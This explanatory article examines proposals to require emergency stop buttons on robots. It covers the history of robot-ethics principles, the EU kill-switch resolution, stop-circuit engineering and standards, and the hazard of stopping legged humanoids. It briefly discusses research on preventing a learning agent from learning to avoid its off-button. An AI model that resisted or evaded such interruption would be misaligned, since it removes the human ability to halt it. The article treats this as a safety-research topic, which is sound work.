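# Should every robot have a mandatory emergency stop? The red-button proposal and human responsibility

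## What is the red-button proposal, and where does it come from?

The red-button proposal would legally require every robot to have a means for a human to halt it at once, so that humans remain responsible for what robots do. The name recalls the red emergency button on factory machinery. For example, a delivery robot might knock over a pedestrian, misclassify the person as a kerb, and keep pushing. Under the proposed law, a passer-by could stop the wheels by pressing a button on the robot's body, and a manufacturer could not sell the robot without that button.

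A red-button requirement is a legal or professional rule that nobody may build, sell or use a robot unless a human can halt it. The emergency stop itself is old and fairly simple, but the rule and the reason behind it are newer and draw on several documents from 2009 to 2018, most of them written for other purposes.

### Four ways of halting a robot

An emergency stop is a function, started by one deliberate human action, that halts a machine's hazardous motion and overrides its other functions. A single action must be enough because a frightened person cannot work through a menu. Only hazardous motion has to stop, so a delivery robot's lights and data recorder may stay on. Because the stop overrides all other functions, the robot must not finish its delivery first.

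In a protective stop, the machine's own safety sensors stop it without a human decision. The delivery robot would have one if a pressure sensor in its bumper cut the drive on contact. Salge (2017), in *Asimov's laws won't stop robots harming humans*, gives the example of robots that assemble cars, which shut down as soon as a person comes near. Salge adds that this response would not suit a self-driving car that has to move to avoid a collision, or a care robot that has to catch someone who is falling. A robot with only a protective stop would fail a red-button requirement, because no human decides to stop it.

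A remote stop is a halt command that someone who is not beside the robot sends over a network. A fleet stop halts all robots of one model, software version or operator. For example, if an operator in the delivery company's control room sees the fallen pedestrian on camera and halts that robot, the operator is using a remote stop. If engineers then trace the mistake to last night's software update and halt every robot running it, they are using a fleet stop.

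All four differ from ending a robot project or withdrawing a product from sale. A stopped robot may be moving again within minutes. A withdrawal is a judgement on a whole design, is usually slow, and does not by itself stop the robots already on the pavement.

The popular term "kill switch" blurs these distinctions. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, reports on a Chinese draft that asks for a one-click off switch for a humanoid robot's emotional features, which is different from halting its arms and legs. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, a United States bill that concerns the most powerful AI systems and not machines on the street.

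### From the factory to robot ethics

The emergency stop comes from the factory, where machine builders put a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background within the operator's reach. It suits that setting well. *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (Gning, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes industrial robots as confined to limited areas, with tasks specified in advance and no direct physical contact with society. It sets them aside for that reason, as less ethically challenging than domestic, medical and military robots. Those conditions don't hold for a robot on the pavement. It travels, and the person who most needs the button may never have seen the robot before and may be lying underneath it.

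In 2009 Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, made an early attempt to write rules for robots in that wider world. They proposed alternatives to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which tell a robot not to injure humans, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Murphy writes on the website of CRASAR, a centre for rescue robotics, that the alternative laws began as a draft written one Saturday morning, out of exasperation that people still treated a literary device as a gold standard for robot ethics. Murphy and Woods objected that Asimov's laws put the robot in charge of safety, when robots could not reliably recognise people, let alone read their intentions, and were legally products whose owner or maker was liable.

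Murphy and Woods addressed their first law to people. It says that a human may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second law requires a robot to respond to humans as appropriate for their roles. Their third gives the robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly.

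These laws don't mention a button, but Murphy and Woods did link stopping to blame. They argued that after an accident, people see the robot as a device and look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it before the harm. They also complained that it was not yet the norm for builders to make a robot stop moving when it lost satellite positioning.

Two of Murphy and Woods's laws, however, make authority over a robot depend on who is asking and on the situation, which is hard to reconcile with a button that anyone can press. A robot that responds to people according to their roles might ignore a hacker, or ask a stranger to have a superior confirm an order. Murphy and Woods also accepted that a pilot may be unable to override some of the software that protects an aircraft when reactions must be very fast.

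### "Humans, not robots"

The proposal's language of responsibility comes from a British set of five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. The rules were written by a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences, who met in September 2010 at a retreat held by two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. The EPSRC put the rules online in 2011, and *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) was their first formal publication. The second rule begins, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." It then asks people to design and operate robots, as far as is practicable, to comply with existing law and with fundamental rights, including privacy. The group wrote each rule in two versions, one in semi-legal language and one for the general public. The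 public version of the second rule omits the sentence about responsible agents.

The commentary on the second rule mentions off-switches once, in brackets. Its example is a care robot that collects information about a vulnerable person day and night and sends it to a hospital. Designers have to weigh the medical benefit against the person's privacy, and an off-switch is one way to protect that privacy. The passage does not discuss using a switch to stop a robot that is crushing someone.

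The drafters took a different approach to the practical side of responsibility in the fifth rule, under which it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. They thought cars, whose keepers are registered with the British licensing agency, were a better model than dogs and cats, which did not have to be registered. The commentary notes that people have an interest in stopping a robot that is causing harm and may also want compensation. With a register, they can find out whom to contact first.

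The drafters also held that if a robot's actions break the law, one or more human beings are always legally and morally responsible, whether or not anyone could have stopped the robot. This is a stronger claim than the red-button proposal makes, and it makes the button less important. The rules were meant to inform debate, not to serve as legislation, and Boden and colleagues call them a living document. They had some influence on practice, since the British standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporated them in 2016.

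On 4 April of that year the AISB, a British society for AI research, held a workshop in Sheffield to re-examine the Principles. The organisers asked whether the Principles were correct as statements about robots, broad enough, and useful to developers and lawmakers. One of the fourteen commentaries submitted was *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* by Bryson (2016), who had helped draft the Principles. In a note added in 2023, Bryson recommended a later set instead, the AI principles that the OECD and the G20 countries endorsed in 2019.

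The workshop participants voted on 14 amendments, additions or reflections. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) reports that nine passed by majority vote, but its breakdown accounts for only seven: six with at least 67% in favour and one with 53%. Several others received between 33% and 47%. The participants agreed unanimously that the Principles needed amending through "a thorough and inclusive process".

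Prescott and Szollosy mention no vote on a stop button, and the commentary by Gning and colleagues does not ask for one, but it does contain an argument that bears on the proposal. Gning and colleagues thought it too ambitious to set common principles for all types of robot across every branch of research and every legal system, and they recommended separate guidance for each group. They gave the bionic prosthesis as an example of something that barely fits the five rules. It fits a red-button requirement no better. An artificial leg is a powered machine that moves near people, but letting a stranger switch it off would be a poor way to protect anyone.

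### The button becomes a rule

The phrase "big red button" entered the debate in 2016 from machine learning research. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a human operator who presses the button to stop a harmful sequence of actions and lead the agent to a safer situation. Newspapers called it "Google's big red button", because Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and presented it as a way to stop dangerous AI. They missed the point of the research, which was how to keep an agent from learning to avoid the button, rather than how to install one.

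Politicians took up the idea within a year. In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted on 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary. A charter annexed to the resolution contains a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The licence for designers says they should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives".

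The wording is less precise than it sounds. "Obvious" is the most useful word, because strangers can only press a button they can find. "Opt-out" suggests a person leaving an arrangement more than a machine stopping. The closing phrase lets a designer argue that a switch would spoil the product. The clause does not specify how quickly the robot must stop or who may stop it. The permission given to users immediately afterwards does not oblige anyone to press the switch.

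The same resolution also contains the claim about responsibility. The preamble to the engineers' code says that it should consider "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", and the main text calls it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, a drafter of the British Principles welcomed the sentence on responsible agents, saying the group had regarded the point as fundamental. But the resolution never presents the switch as a consequence of human responsibility. It also asks the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would themselves have to make good the damage they cause, which would shift some responsibility from humans to robots.

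The charter treats ending a project separately from the kill switch, which is a feature of the robot. If a study is unethical, the research ethics committee should consider withdrawing its approval after a review, and the research should stop.

Press coverage made the text sound stricter than it was. The Slashdot headline *Europe calls for mandatory kill switches on robots* described a draft by the parliamentarian Mady Delvaux, but the CNNMoney report quoted beneath it said only that designers "should" include such switches. The adopted version also says "should", and a parliamentary resolution of this kind does not bind manufacturers. The binding rules on emergency stops come chiefly from machinery law.

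An explicit legal duty appears in *Robot Rules* (2018), a book by the lawyer Jacob Turner. Turner lists a "kill switch law" among several possible basic laws for AI, including duties to make an AI system's status clear and to explain at least part of its reasoning. The law might require AI systems to include a mechanism for safely interrupting their operations, temporarily or permanently. The wording is tentative and covers software as well as robots. It improves on the Parliament's wording by specifying that the interruption be safe. The chapter cites Orseau and Armstrong, so by then the button from machine-learning theory had become part of a proposal for legislation.

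### The argument in four steps

Put together, these sources yield an argument that can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Humans must answer for what robots do.
2. Nobody can answer for what they cannot stop.
3. A stop exists reliably only if it is required.
4. So the law should require every robot to have one.

The least disputed step is that humans must answer for what robots do. Boden and colleagues state this outright, and the European Parliament notes that current law cannot hold a robot itself liable. A person can answer for a harm by paying for it or by deserving blame for it. Compulsory insurance and a register, both of which the resolution also recommends, would get the injured pedestrian compensated even if the robot had no button. The button can therefore add something only where blame or a duty to step in is at stake. Whether it does is discussed under a later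 question, "Does a stop button keep humans responsible?"

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can answer for what they cannot stop, which is false as a statement about law. The European Parliament's resolution itself notes that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for a robot's acts, meaning liable without proof of fault. Even where fault is required, the test in the resolution is whether someone could have foreseen and avoided the harm, and a company can avoid harm by never deploying the robot.

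The proposal works better as a claim about blame, though only for harms that last. No bystander could have prevented the first half-second in which the delivery robot struck the pedestrian. The robot then kept pushing for a minute, which a bystander could have ended, but only with a working button. How much of a typical robot accident falls in that later period is an empirical question, discussed under "Can a person notice the danger and press in time?" Two other sections cover whether the button can be relied on, "How does an emergency stop work inside a robot?" for the hardware and "Does being stopped teach a learning robot the wrong lesson?" for machines that adapt.

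Murphy and Woods offered some evidence that robots will reliably have a stop only if one is required. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to make onboard software refuse dangerous moves, but many expensive robots still lacked the feature in 2009. Murphy and Woods suspected that customers saw no reason to pay for the extra sensors because they were overconfident that nothing would go wrong. A button costs much less than a set of sensors, so the comparison is imperfect, and fear of lawsuits may lead some makers to add a button without any new rule. The case for a new rule also depends heavily on how many robots existing rules already cover, as discussed in "What does the law already require?"

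The premises do not support a conclusion about every robot. The European Parliament wanted smart robots to be defined by features such as sensing, adapting to their surroundings and having at least a minor physical body, with learning optional. A robot vacuum cleaner would arguably meet that definition, and a surgical robot might too. Stopping the vacuum cleaner endangers nobody, but stopping a surgical robot in the middle of an operation could harm the patient. "When is stopping a robot more dangerous than letting it run?" covers machines that are dangerous to stop, and "Who should be able to stop a robot or a fleet, and on what evidence?" covers passers-by who press the button by mistake or out of malice. "What should a red-button requirement say?" discusses how to word a rule that could handle these cases.

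## How does an emergency stop work inside a robot?

The red-button proposal depends on the button stopping the robot. A chain of electrical and mechanical parts connects the button to the wheels, and any of these parts can fail. For example, a wheeled robot with one arm might be carrying a 5-kilogram box of parts across a workshop when the arm swings towards a worker and a colleague hits the red button on the robot's body.

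### From the button to the brakes

While the robot runs normally, a small current flows through closed contacts behind the button. Pressing the button opens the contacts, and the loss of current signals the robot to stop. Engineers design the circuit this way so that a cut cable or a loose plug also stops the robot. If pressing the button switched a current on instead, a cut cable would disable the button without anyone noticing.

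The electrical contacts inside a stop button can weld together when too much current passes through them. If a rigid link connects the button to the contacts, the force of the hand pulls the weld apart. Engineers call this direct opening action, and the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), a guidance paper on machinery law, recommends it for electrical stop buttons. Once pressed, the button latches in place. The current standard for such buttons, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), includes tests of the latch and tests with hammer blows, shocks and vibration.

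Wires run from the button's contacts to a safety relay, a small box of switches. When the current from the button stops, the relay removes the signal that permits the motors to run. More complex robots instead have a safety controller, a dedicated computer that does the same job and also handles bumpers, laser scanners and speed limits.

The motor drives come next, and they convert battery power into the precisely timed currents that make a motor turn. Many drives have an input called safe torque off. Without a signal at that input, the drive cannot produce those currents, so the motor has no turning force even though the battery is still connected.

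When the motors stop producing turning force, the wheels can keep rolling, and gravity pulls the arm and the box down. In an arm's joints, springs therefore usually press the brakes shut unless a powered electromagnet holds them open. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes arms of this kind, whose mechanical brakes hold every joint in place when the power is cut.

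The electrical steps usually take a small fraction of a second. Slowing the moving mass often takes longer, and how long depends on speed, load and slope. The human's reaction time adds to the total, as discussed in the section on whether a person can press the button in time.

### Why the planning software has no part in it

In this design, the stop signal bypasses the program that plans the robot's actions. That program may have made the arm swing at the worker, or it may have stopped running, so a stop signal routed through it might depend on the part that had just failed. During testing, the main computer of the robot built by Lenz and colleagues once froze completely. It had a watchdog, a timer that forces a restart unless the software regularly resets it, but rebooting took up to a minute. A stop command sent to the frozen computer would have had no effect.

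Robots that run on language models give another reason to keep the emergency stop separate from the control software. *Enabling Novel Mission Operations and Interactions with ROSA* (Royce, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that lets people operate robots in ordinary language. Its developers gave the model written instructions about the robot and its limits. They found that the model treated these more as heuristics than as definitive rules, and that contradictory or ambiguous instructions could make it behave inconsistently. An instruction to halt whenever someone shouts "stop" might be convenient on such a robot, but it could not serve as the emergency stop.

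The case for keeping the emergency stop separate from the planning program still applies even though newer models follow instructions more reliably than those of 2024. Engineers can test a relay and a pair of contacts in every possible state, but they cannot do that with a planning program, and they would have to start again after each software update.

### How reliable the chain has to be

A relay can fail with its contacts stuck closed, and nobody would find out until the button was needed. Safety circuits therefore often have two channels, each with its own button contact, wiring and relay, and either channel can stop the motors alone.

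A redundant stop circuit also needs to check itself. If one relay sticks, the other still stops the robot, so the fault can go unnoticed and leave the robot running with only one working channel. A safety relay therefore compares its two channels and blocks a restart if only one of them has opened. Safety controllers can also send brief test pulses down the wires to detect short circuits. Some faults show up only when the contacts move, which is a good reason to press the button on a schedule.

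Engineers grade an emergency stop's reliability in performance levels, which run from a (lowest) to e (highest) in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. The grade depends on the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that leaves the stop unable to work. For level c, the limit is three in a million per hour. At that limit, a single robot running day and night would have such a failure about once in 38 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have about 26 a year. Such a failure can hurt someone only if the button is needed before the operator finds the fault.

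The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot, and a second part covers the finished installation. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, describes the changes from the 2011 edition. That edition required level d and a two-channel structure for safety functions in general. The new one sets a default level for each function, such as c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop, which the robot's sensors trigger. Designers may depart from the defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only level b.

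According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot-controls maker KEBA, the standard no longer requires two channels if the failure rate is low enough. A red-button law that required two separate circuits would therefore be stricter than the current factory standard. A law that set a maximum failure rate would let engineers choose how to meet it.

### What happens to the arm and the box

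Cutting the power immediately is only one way to stop a robot. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the current text of the electrical standard IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three stop categories by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* briefly defines them. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) added the latest amendment to the European version of the standard, and national bodies have until April 2028 to withdraw conflicting standards.

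A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. If the arm is swinging a box, it keeps moving until the brakes grip, and the box may leave its planned path because each joint stops at its own rate. The jolt may also make the box slip. If the gripper is a vacuum cup or an electromagnet that also loses power, the box falls, possibly onto the worker the emergency stop was meant to protect. A gripper held shut by springs would keep hold of the box.

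A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while they slow the arm down, then cuts the power. The arm can stay on its path and keep the box level, and the brakes close only once it is still. This is gentler, but it relies on the drive to slow the arm correctly when something has already gone wrong. A common safeguard is a timer in the safety controller. When the time runs out, the controller cuts the power even if the arm is still moving.

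In a category 2 stop, the motors slow the arm in the same way and then stay on, holding the box up against gravity. The robot can resume quickly, and the gripper never loses power, but a fault in a powered drive could set the arm moving again. ISO 10218-1 has a separate clause on monitored standstill, a function that checks whether a stationary robot stays still.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. The choice between them depends on the risk assessment. Both end with the power off. This suits an arm on a bench or a robot on four wheels, but not a two-legged robot that falls over without power.

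### Pressing the button and resetting it

The current edition of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), has been under periodic review since October 2025. The standard applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The stop must be available at all times and in every operating mode. It takes priority over other functions except protective ones, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire. For the same reason, a magnetic clamp may have to stay on after someone presses the button.

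Another clause, which affects the red-button proposal more directly, requires the designer to make the stop safe enough that a person can decide to press it without considering what will happen next. Peter Still, a member of the team that maintains IEC 60204-1, took the same view in Hoist Magazine. Some people had told him that untrained staff should not have access to the button, because stopping certain machines could be dangerous. He replied that such machines had something fundamentally wrong with their design. This puts the burden of thinking about the consequences on the manufacturer, which has months to do so, rather than on a passer-by who has a second. The requirement is demanding, and some useful robots may not be able to meet it.

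One button should normally stop the whole machine. ISO 13850 allows smaller zones where stopping all linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, provided that people can tell which button stops what. A team can break this rule by accident if it bolts a bought arm onto a bought wheeled base and ends up with a separate button for each. Someone in the workshop could then stop the wheels while the arm keeps swinging.

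ISO 13850 requires a red button on a yellow background, and under IEC 60204-1 the button of a working emergency stop must stay red whether or not its light is on. For illuminated buttons in a fixed position, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers (IFA) gives mounting heights of 0.6 to 1.7 metres and a viewing distance of up to 5 metres in *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019). A low delivery robot may have no surface at that height, so its designer would have to find another way to put the button within view and reach.

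A collar around the button can prevent accidental presses, which are likely on a robot that brushes past people and furniture. The European Commission accepts collars that don't make the button hard to reach, but in principle rejects full collars unless tests show they are suitable. It also rejects a design that puts the red button on a hinged flap over the stop switch, because the button would do nothing if someone left the flap open.

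After someone presses the button, the stop stays in force until a person resets it by hand. Until then, no start command may work, and the reset itself must not start the machine. In the workshop, someone has to release the latched button and then give a separate start command, because the worker may still have a hand under the arm. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, advice from a maker of safety equipment, adds that people may reset the stop only at the button that was pressed, not from a central control room. The person resetting it can then probably see whether the danger has passed.

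The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also requires a normal stop for occasions such as the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, this stop should halt the robot safely, without dropping its load, and is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Staff who have no other convenient way to stop a robot will press the red button every evening, which may wear out the brakes and make a pressed button look routine.

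### A supplement to guards and sensors

ISO 13850 classes the emergency stop as a complementary protective measure and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for guards or other safety functions. The main reason is that someone must notice the danger, reach the button and press it, and by then the arm may already have hit a worker. A fence, by contrast, keeps the worker away from the arm, and a laser scanner can stop the arm before it reaches anyone.

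ISO 10218-2 distinguishes two kinds of contact between a robot and a person. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move away. In quasi-static contact, it clamps a hand or a leg that cannot get free. The standard sets force and pressure limits for robots that work without fences. A bystander pressing the emergency stop can help mainly with clamping, because it lasts long enough for someone to react, as the delivery robot's pushing did.

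Stopping a robot may not free a trapped person, because closed brakes can hold the arm in place against them. ISO 10218-1 therefore covers moving a robot without drive power and the information about this that the instruction handbook must include.

The standard's default levels follow the same order of priority, with level c for the button and level d for the sensors, so it tolerates more failures in the human-operated stop than in the automatic one. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few. A law that required only a button would cover just one of these functions, which works late.

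ISO 10218 does not cover most of the robots that prompted the red-button proposal. It applies to workplaces that the public cannot enter and where the operators are working adults. It excludes consumer products, medical and healthcare robots, and service robots that the public can access. Makers of delivery robots can still use its methods, and ISO 13850 is not limited to factories.

### When the robot moves away from its button

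A drilling machine stays in place, but a mobile robot carries its stop button with it, so someone who sees trouble from 10 metres away would have to chase it. The usual solution is a wireless stop on a hand-held transmitter. This brings back the problem of the cut cable, because the robot can't distinguish a stop command that never arrives from no command at all.

Designers make wirelessly controlled robots stop when they lose the transmitter's signal. The relevant standard, IEC 62745, *Safety of machinery* (2017), distinguishes active stops from passive ones. An active stop happens when the transmitter sends a stop signal. A passive stop happens when the robot no longer receives a valid signal, perhaps because it is out of range, the transmitter's battery is flat or there is radio interference. The transmitter therefore has to keep sending messages, called frames, even when the operator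 isn't giving a command. These neutral frames maintain the link without causing hazardous movement.

The robot must not start again just because the signal returns. Otherwise, if an operator kept pushing the joystick forward during the dropout, the robot would lurch forward when the signal came back. Under IEC 62745, before the robot can move again, the receiver must get a neutral frame and the operator must take a deliberate action, such as releasing the joystick and pushing it again.

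Interference can also corrupt a frame so that it looks like a different, valid command. One option in the standard is to keep the probability of accepting such a frame below one in 100 million, assuming that interference flips one bit in every thousand. For safety functions there is a further limit, on undetected errors per hour:

Λ = R × ν × b

The hourly rate of undetected errors, Λ, is R × ν × b, where R is the probability of an undetected error in one frame, ν is the number of safety-related frames per hour, and b is the number of receivers. Λ must stay below 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the function. Suppose a stop function has the level c limit of three dangerous failures per million hours and sends ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, to one receiver. Λ must then be below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so R must be below about 8 × 10⁻¹³, slightly less than one in a trillion.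 The limit for a single frame is far stricter than the hourly limit because the robot receives so many frames.

The designer also has to decide how long the signal can be missing before the robot stops. A short limit causes needless stops in places crowded with radio signals, while a long one lets the robot travel further without supervision. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, a robot with a one-second limit travels 1.5 metres before its brakes start to act.

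In Hoist Magazine, Still argued that a wireless transmitter should almost never be the only emergency stop. The operator may carry it off in a pocket, where nobody else can reach it, or its battery may run out. Someone who resets it far from the machine may not see why the machine stopped. A bystander might also waste vital seconds on a switched-off transmitter lying on a bench. The article quoted an earlier edition of IEC 60204-1 that prohibited labelling a transmitter's stop button as an emergency stop.

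The rules have since become more permissive. Control Design's *Standards guide the use of e-stops* confirms that wireless emergency stops are allowed if they meet certain standards, including ISO 13850 and IEC 62745. ISO 13850 now requires designers to prevent confusion between active and inactive buttons, for example with a button that lights up red only when it works. The light then becomes a safety function too. On a hand-held transmitter, the IFA considers a lit button that doesn't work a worse fault than an unlit one that does, because someone will press it and wait for the machine to stop. The IFA also assumes that the transmitter supplements fixed buttons on the machine. Still's practical objections are therefore still good reasons to keep a button on the robot's body. The section on who should be able to stop a robot discusses who else might send or block a wireless stop.

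With a hold-to-run control, the robot moves only while a person holds a button, so it stops if the operator faints or drops the controller. ISO 10218 has a related enabling function, which triggers a protective stop when the switch is released and has a default performance level of d. On many enabling switches, squeezing hard also stops the robot, since a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. Hold-to-run alone does not meet the definition of an emergency stop, because pressing the button again restarts the motion without a reset. It also requires someone's full attention, which makes it unsuitable for a robot meant to work alone.

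### Two robots in the field

For *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), Bu, Bremers and colleagues drove two robotic rubbish bins around public plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn for about 20 hours over two summers. The robots ran on motors from old hoverboards. Hidden researchers steered them by Wi-Fi, while people in the plaza assumed the robots were autonomous. The team thought a physical stop button was impractical on a mobile robot, so they used hold-to-run, in which the motors idled unless an operator was holding down a button on a gamepad.

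In early testing this was not enough. If a robot went out of range just before the stop command reached it, its motor controller kept executing the last command it had received. Releasing the button did not help because the release also had to reach the robot as a message, and no change to the operator's software could help while the link was down. The team added a watchdog to the motor controller board. If the board received no signal for one second, it shut the motors down regardless of earlier commands, and a researcher then had to clear the lock. During normal operation the system kept sending signals even when the commanded speed was zero, much like the neutral frames of IEC 62745.

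The watchdog sat next to the motors, below all the software that could fail, but it could detect only a missing signal. If the robot's onboard computer had kept repeating the last command by itself, the motor board would have kept receiving signals and the robot would have kept driving. The regular signal therefore has to come from the operator's end of the link. The hidden operators could stop the robots, but hold-to-run gave passers-by nothing to press. Whether that would satisfy a red-button requirement depends on whether "a human" in the rule means any human.

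Lenz and colleagues built a telepresence robot, which lets a distant person see, speak and handle objects through it. It weighs about 140 kilograms and has two arms on a wheeled base. Because it shakes hands and works alongside people, the team gave it two stops. A wireless stop makes the arms and head hold their position and cuts power to the wheels, so that a helper can push the robot away. A button on the robot cuts battery power to everything, including the sensors and the main computer.

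Each stop suits a different emergency. If the robot is holding a heavy object above someone's foot, the wireless stop keeps the object where it is. But holding a position takes power and a working arm controller, so for the arms this is closer to category 2, which ISO 13850 does not allow for an emergency stop. The wireless stop also leaves the wheels unpowered, so the robot might roll away on a slope. The button on the body is close to a pure category 0 stop and works even if every program on the robot has crashed. But it also stops the main computer from recording at the moment investigators would most want to know about. A separately powered recorder would keep running.

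The arms also stop by themselves when they detect an unsafe situation, such as hitting something at speed. The team modified the arms' software to restart them automatically, but only if nobody had triggered the manual emergency stop. The main computer also resumes work automatically after a watchdog reboot. Because the robot can recover from so many faults by itself, a stop triggered by a person must stay in force until a person lifts it.

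### What a robot project has to do

A team that wanted to meet a red-button requirement could work through the list below, which draws on the standards and the two field cases. The team should start early, because a 2026 draft revision of ISO 13849-2, the standard on validating safety controls, treats checking as part of design. IBF Solutions takes this to mean that teams cannot leave checking until the end of a project.

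Design:

- Put a red button on a yellow background where a stranger can see and reach it, if possible even from the ground.
- Connect the button to the motor drives through a safety relay or safety controller, bypassing the planning computer.
- Make one press stop the wheels, the arm and the tool together.
- Choose stop category 0 or 1 and decide what should happen to the load, on a slope as well as on the flat.
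- Make the loss of any wireless control link stop the robot, with a time limit that suits its top speed.
- Require a manual reset and then a separate start command.
- Add the guards, sensors, force limits and normal stop that the risk assessment calls for.
- Provide a way to move the stopped robot off a trapped person.

Test:

- Press the button in every operating mode, including once with the planning computer frozen.
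- Measure stopping time and distance at full speed, with the heaviest load and on the steepest permitted slope.
- Disconnect each wire in turn, simulate a stuck contact, and check that the robot stops or cannot restart.
- Carry the transmitter out of range with the joystick pushed forward, then bring it back.
- Ask people who have never seen the robot to stop it.

Document:

- The performance level of each safety function, with the calculation behind it.
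- The measured stopping distances, and what each button stops.
- The range and battery life of any transmitter, and where staff keep it when it is switched off.
- Who inspects the robot before a reset, and what they check.
- How often staff test the button, with a dated record of every test and every real press.

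## When is stopping a robot more dangerous than letting it run?

Some robots cannot easily meet ISO 13850's requirement for a stop that anyone can press without thinking. A two-legged robot may fall on the person who pressed the button, and if a driverless car stops in a fast lane, the car behind may hit it.

### Who is exposed to what

A robot's safe state is the condition in which it endangers people least once it has stopped, though it need not be motionless or unpowered. To find this state, a designer can list the people near the robot and ask what threatens each of them when the motion ends, and then when the power ends. The answers often differ. For example, a magnetic gripper holding a box above a worker keeps its grip when it stops moving but drops the box when it loses power.

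Stopping a robot can endanger people who are relying on it. If it stops while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, the patient is stranded partway. A stopped robot can also be dangerous because of where it is, such as in a traffic lane just around a bend, where drivers come upon it suddenly.

A simple inequality shows why this matters to whoever presses the button. Let p be the probability that the robot is about to cause an accident that a stop would prevent, H the harm from that accident, and S the average harm from the stop itself. Stopping is the better choice when

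p × H > S

If stopping a robot would do a tenth as much harm as the accident, people should press the button only if they think an accident is more than 10% likely. A passer-by has no time to work that out. If the designer makes stopping nearly harmless, almost any suspicion is reason enough to press.

### Robots that need power to stand

A dynamically stable robot, such as a two-legged humanoid, needs power and active control to stay upright, whereas a table stays up because its weight falls inside the area between its legs. The robot's motors constantly correct its balance. In mid-step, its weight may lie outside the foot on the ground, and it then falls unless the next foot lands in time.

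Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, report the findings of a study group at the IEEE, an international engineering association. A fixed robot arm is conventionally made safe by closing its brakes and cutting its power, but Prather and Keller argue that engineers must assume a humanoid locked in one pose is unstable. Most robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stands by itself. The study group found one exception, an American standard for industrial mobile robots that doesn't exclude legged machines, but it covers tipping only when caused by a payload that is too heavy or too far out.

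Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and all but two makers cover their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs almost twice as much, at 129 kilograms, and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is about 0.9 metres up, a fall releases roughly 129 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1,100 joules, about as much as a 20-kilogram sack dropped from nearly 6 metres.

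If cutting a humanoid's power makes brakes lock its joints, the robot topples rigidly. A uniform rod of Digit 5's height, starting from a lean of five degrees, takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor, and its top lands at about 7 metres per second. If the joints go limp, the legs fold and the robot lands closer to its feet. Either way, anyone pressing a button on its chest is at arm's length, within the area it can hit. A button on the body is still useful, but only if pressing it does more than cut the power.

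t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*, a German version of an MIT Technology Review article, describes an earlier Digit at a trade fair in March 2025. It moved boxes for some time, then collapsed onto the concrete floor and dropped its load. Prather told the magazine that the traditional red button doesn't really work on a humanoid, because the robot will probably fall over, and this can be a greater risk than letting it carry on.

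No one knows how often such falls would injure people. Humanoid makers interviewed for Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. That is only mildly reassuring. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for Agility's robots, but the earlier models had to work behind physical barriers, where they could not fall on anyone.

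### Getting a humanoid down

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication with it failed, the robot fell. Stopping on a lost signal had worked well for the robotic rubbish bins in New York, but it created a new hazard for a robot on legs.

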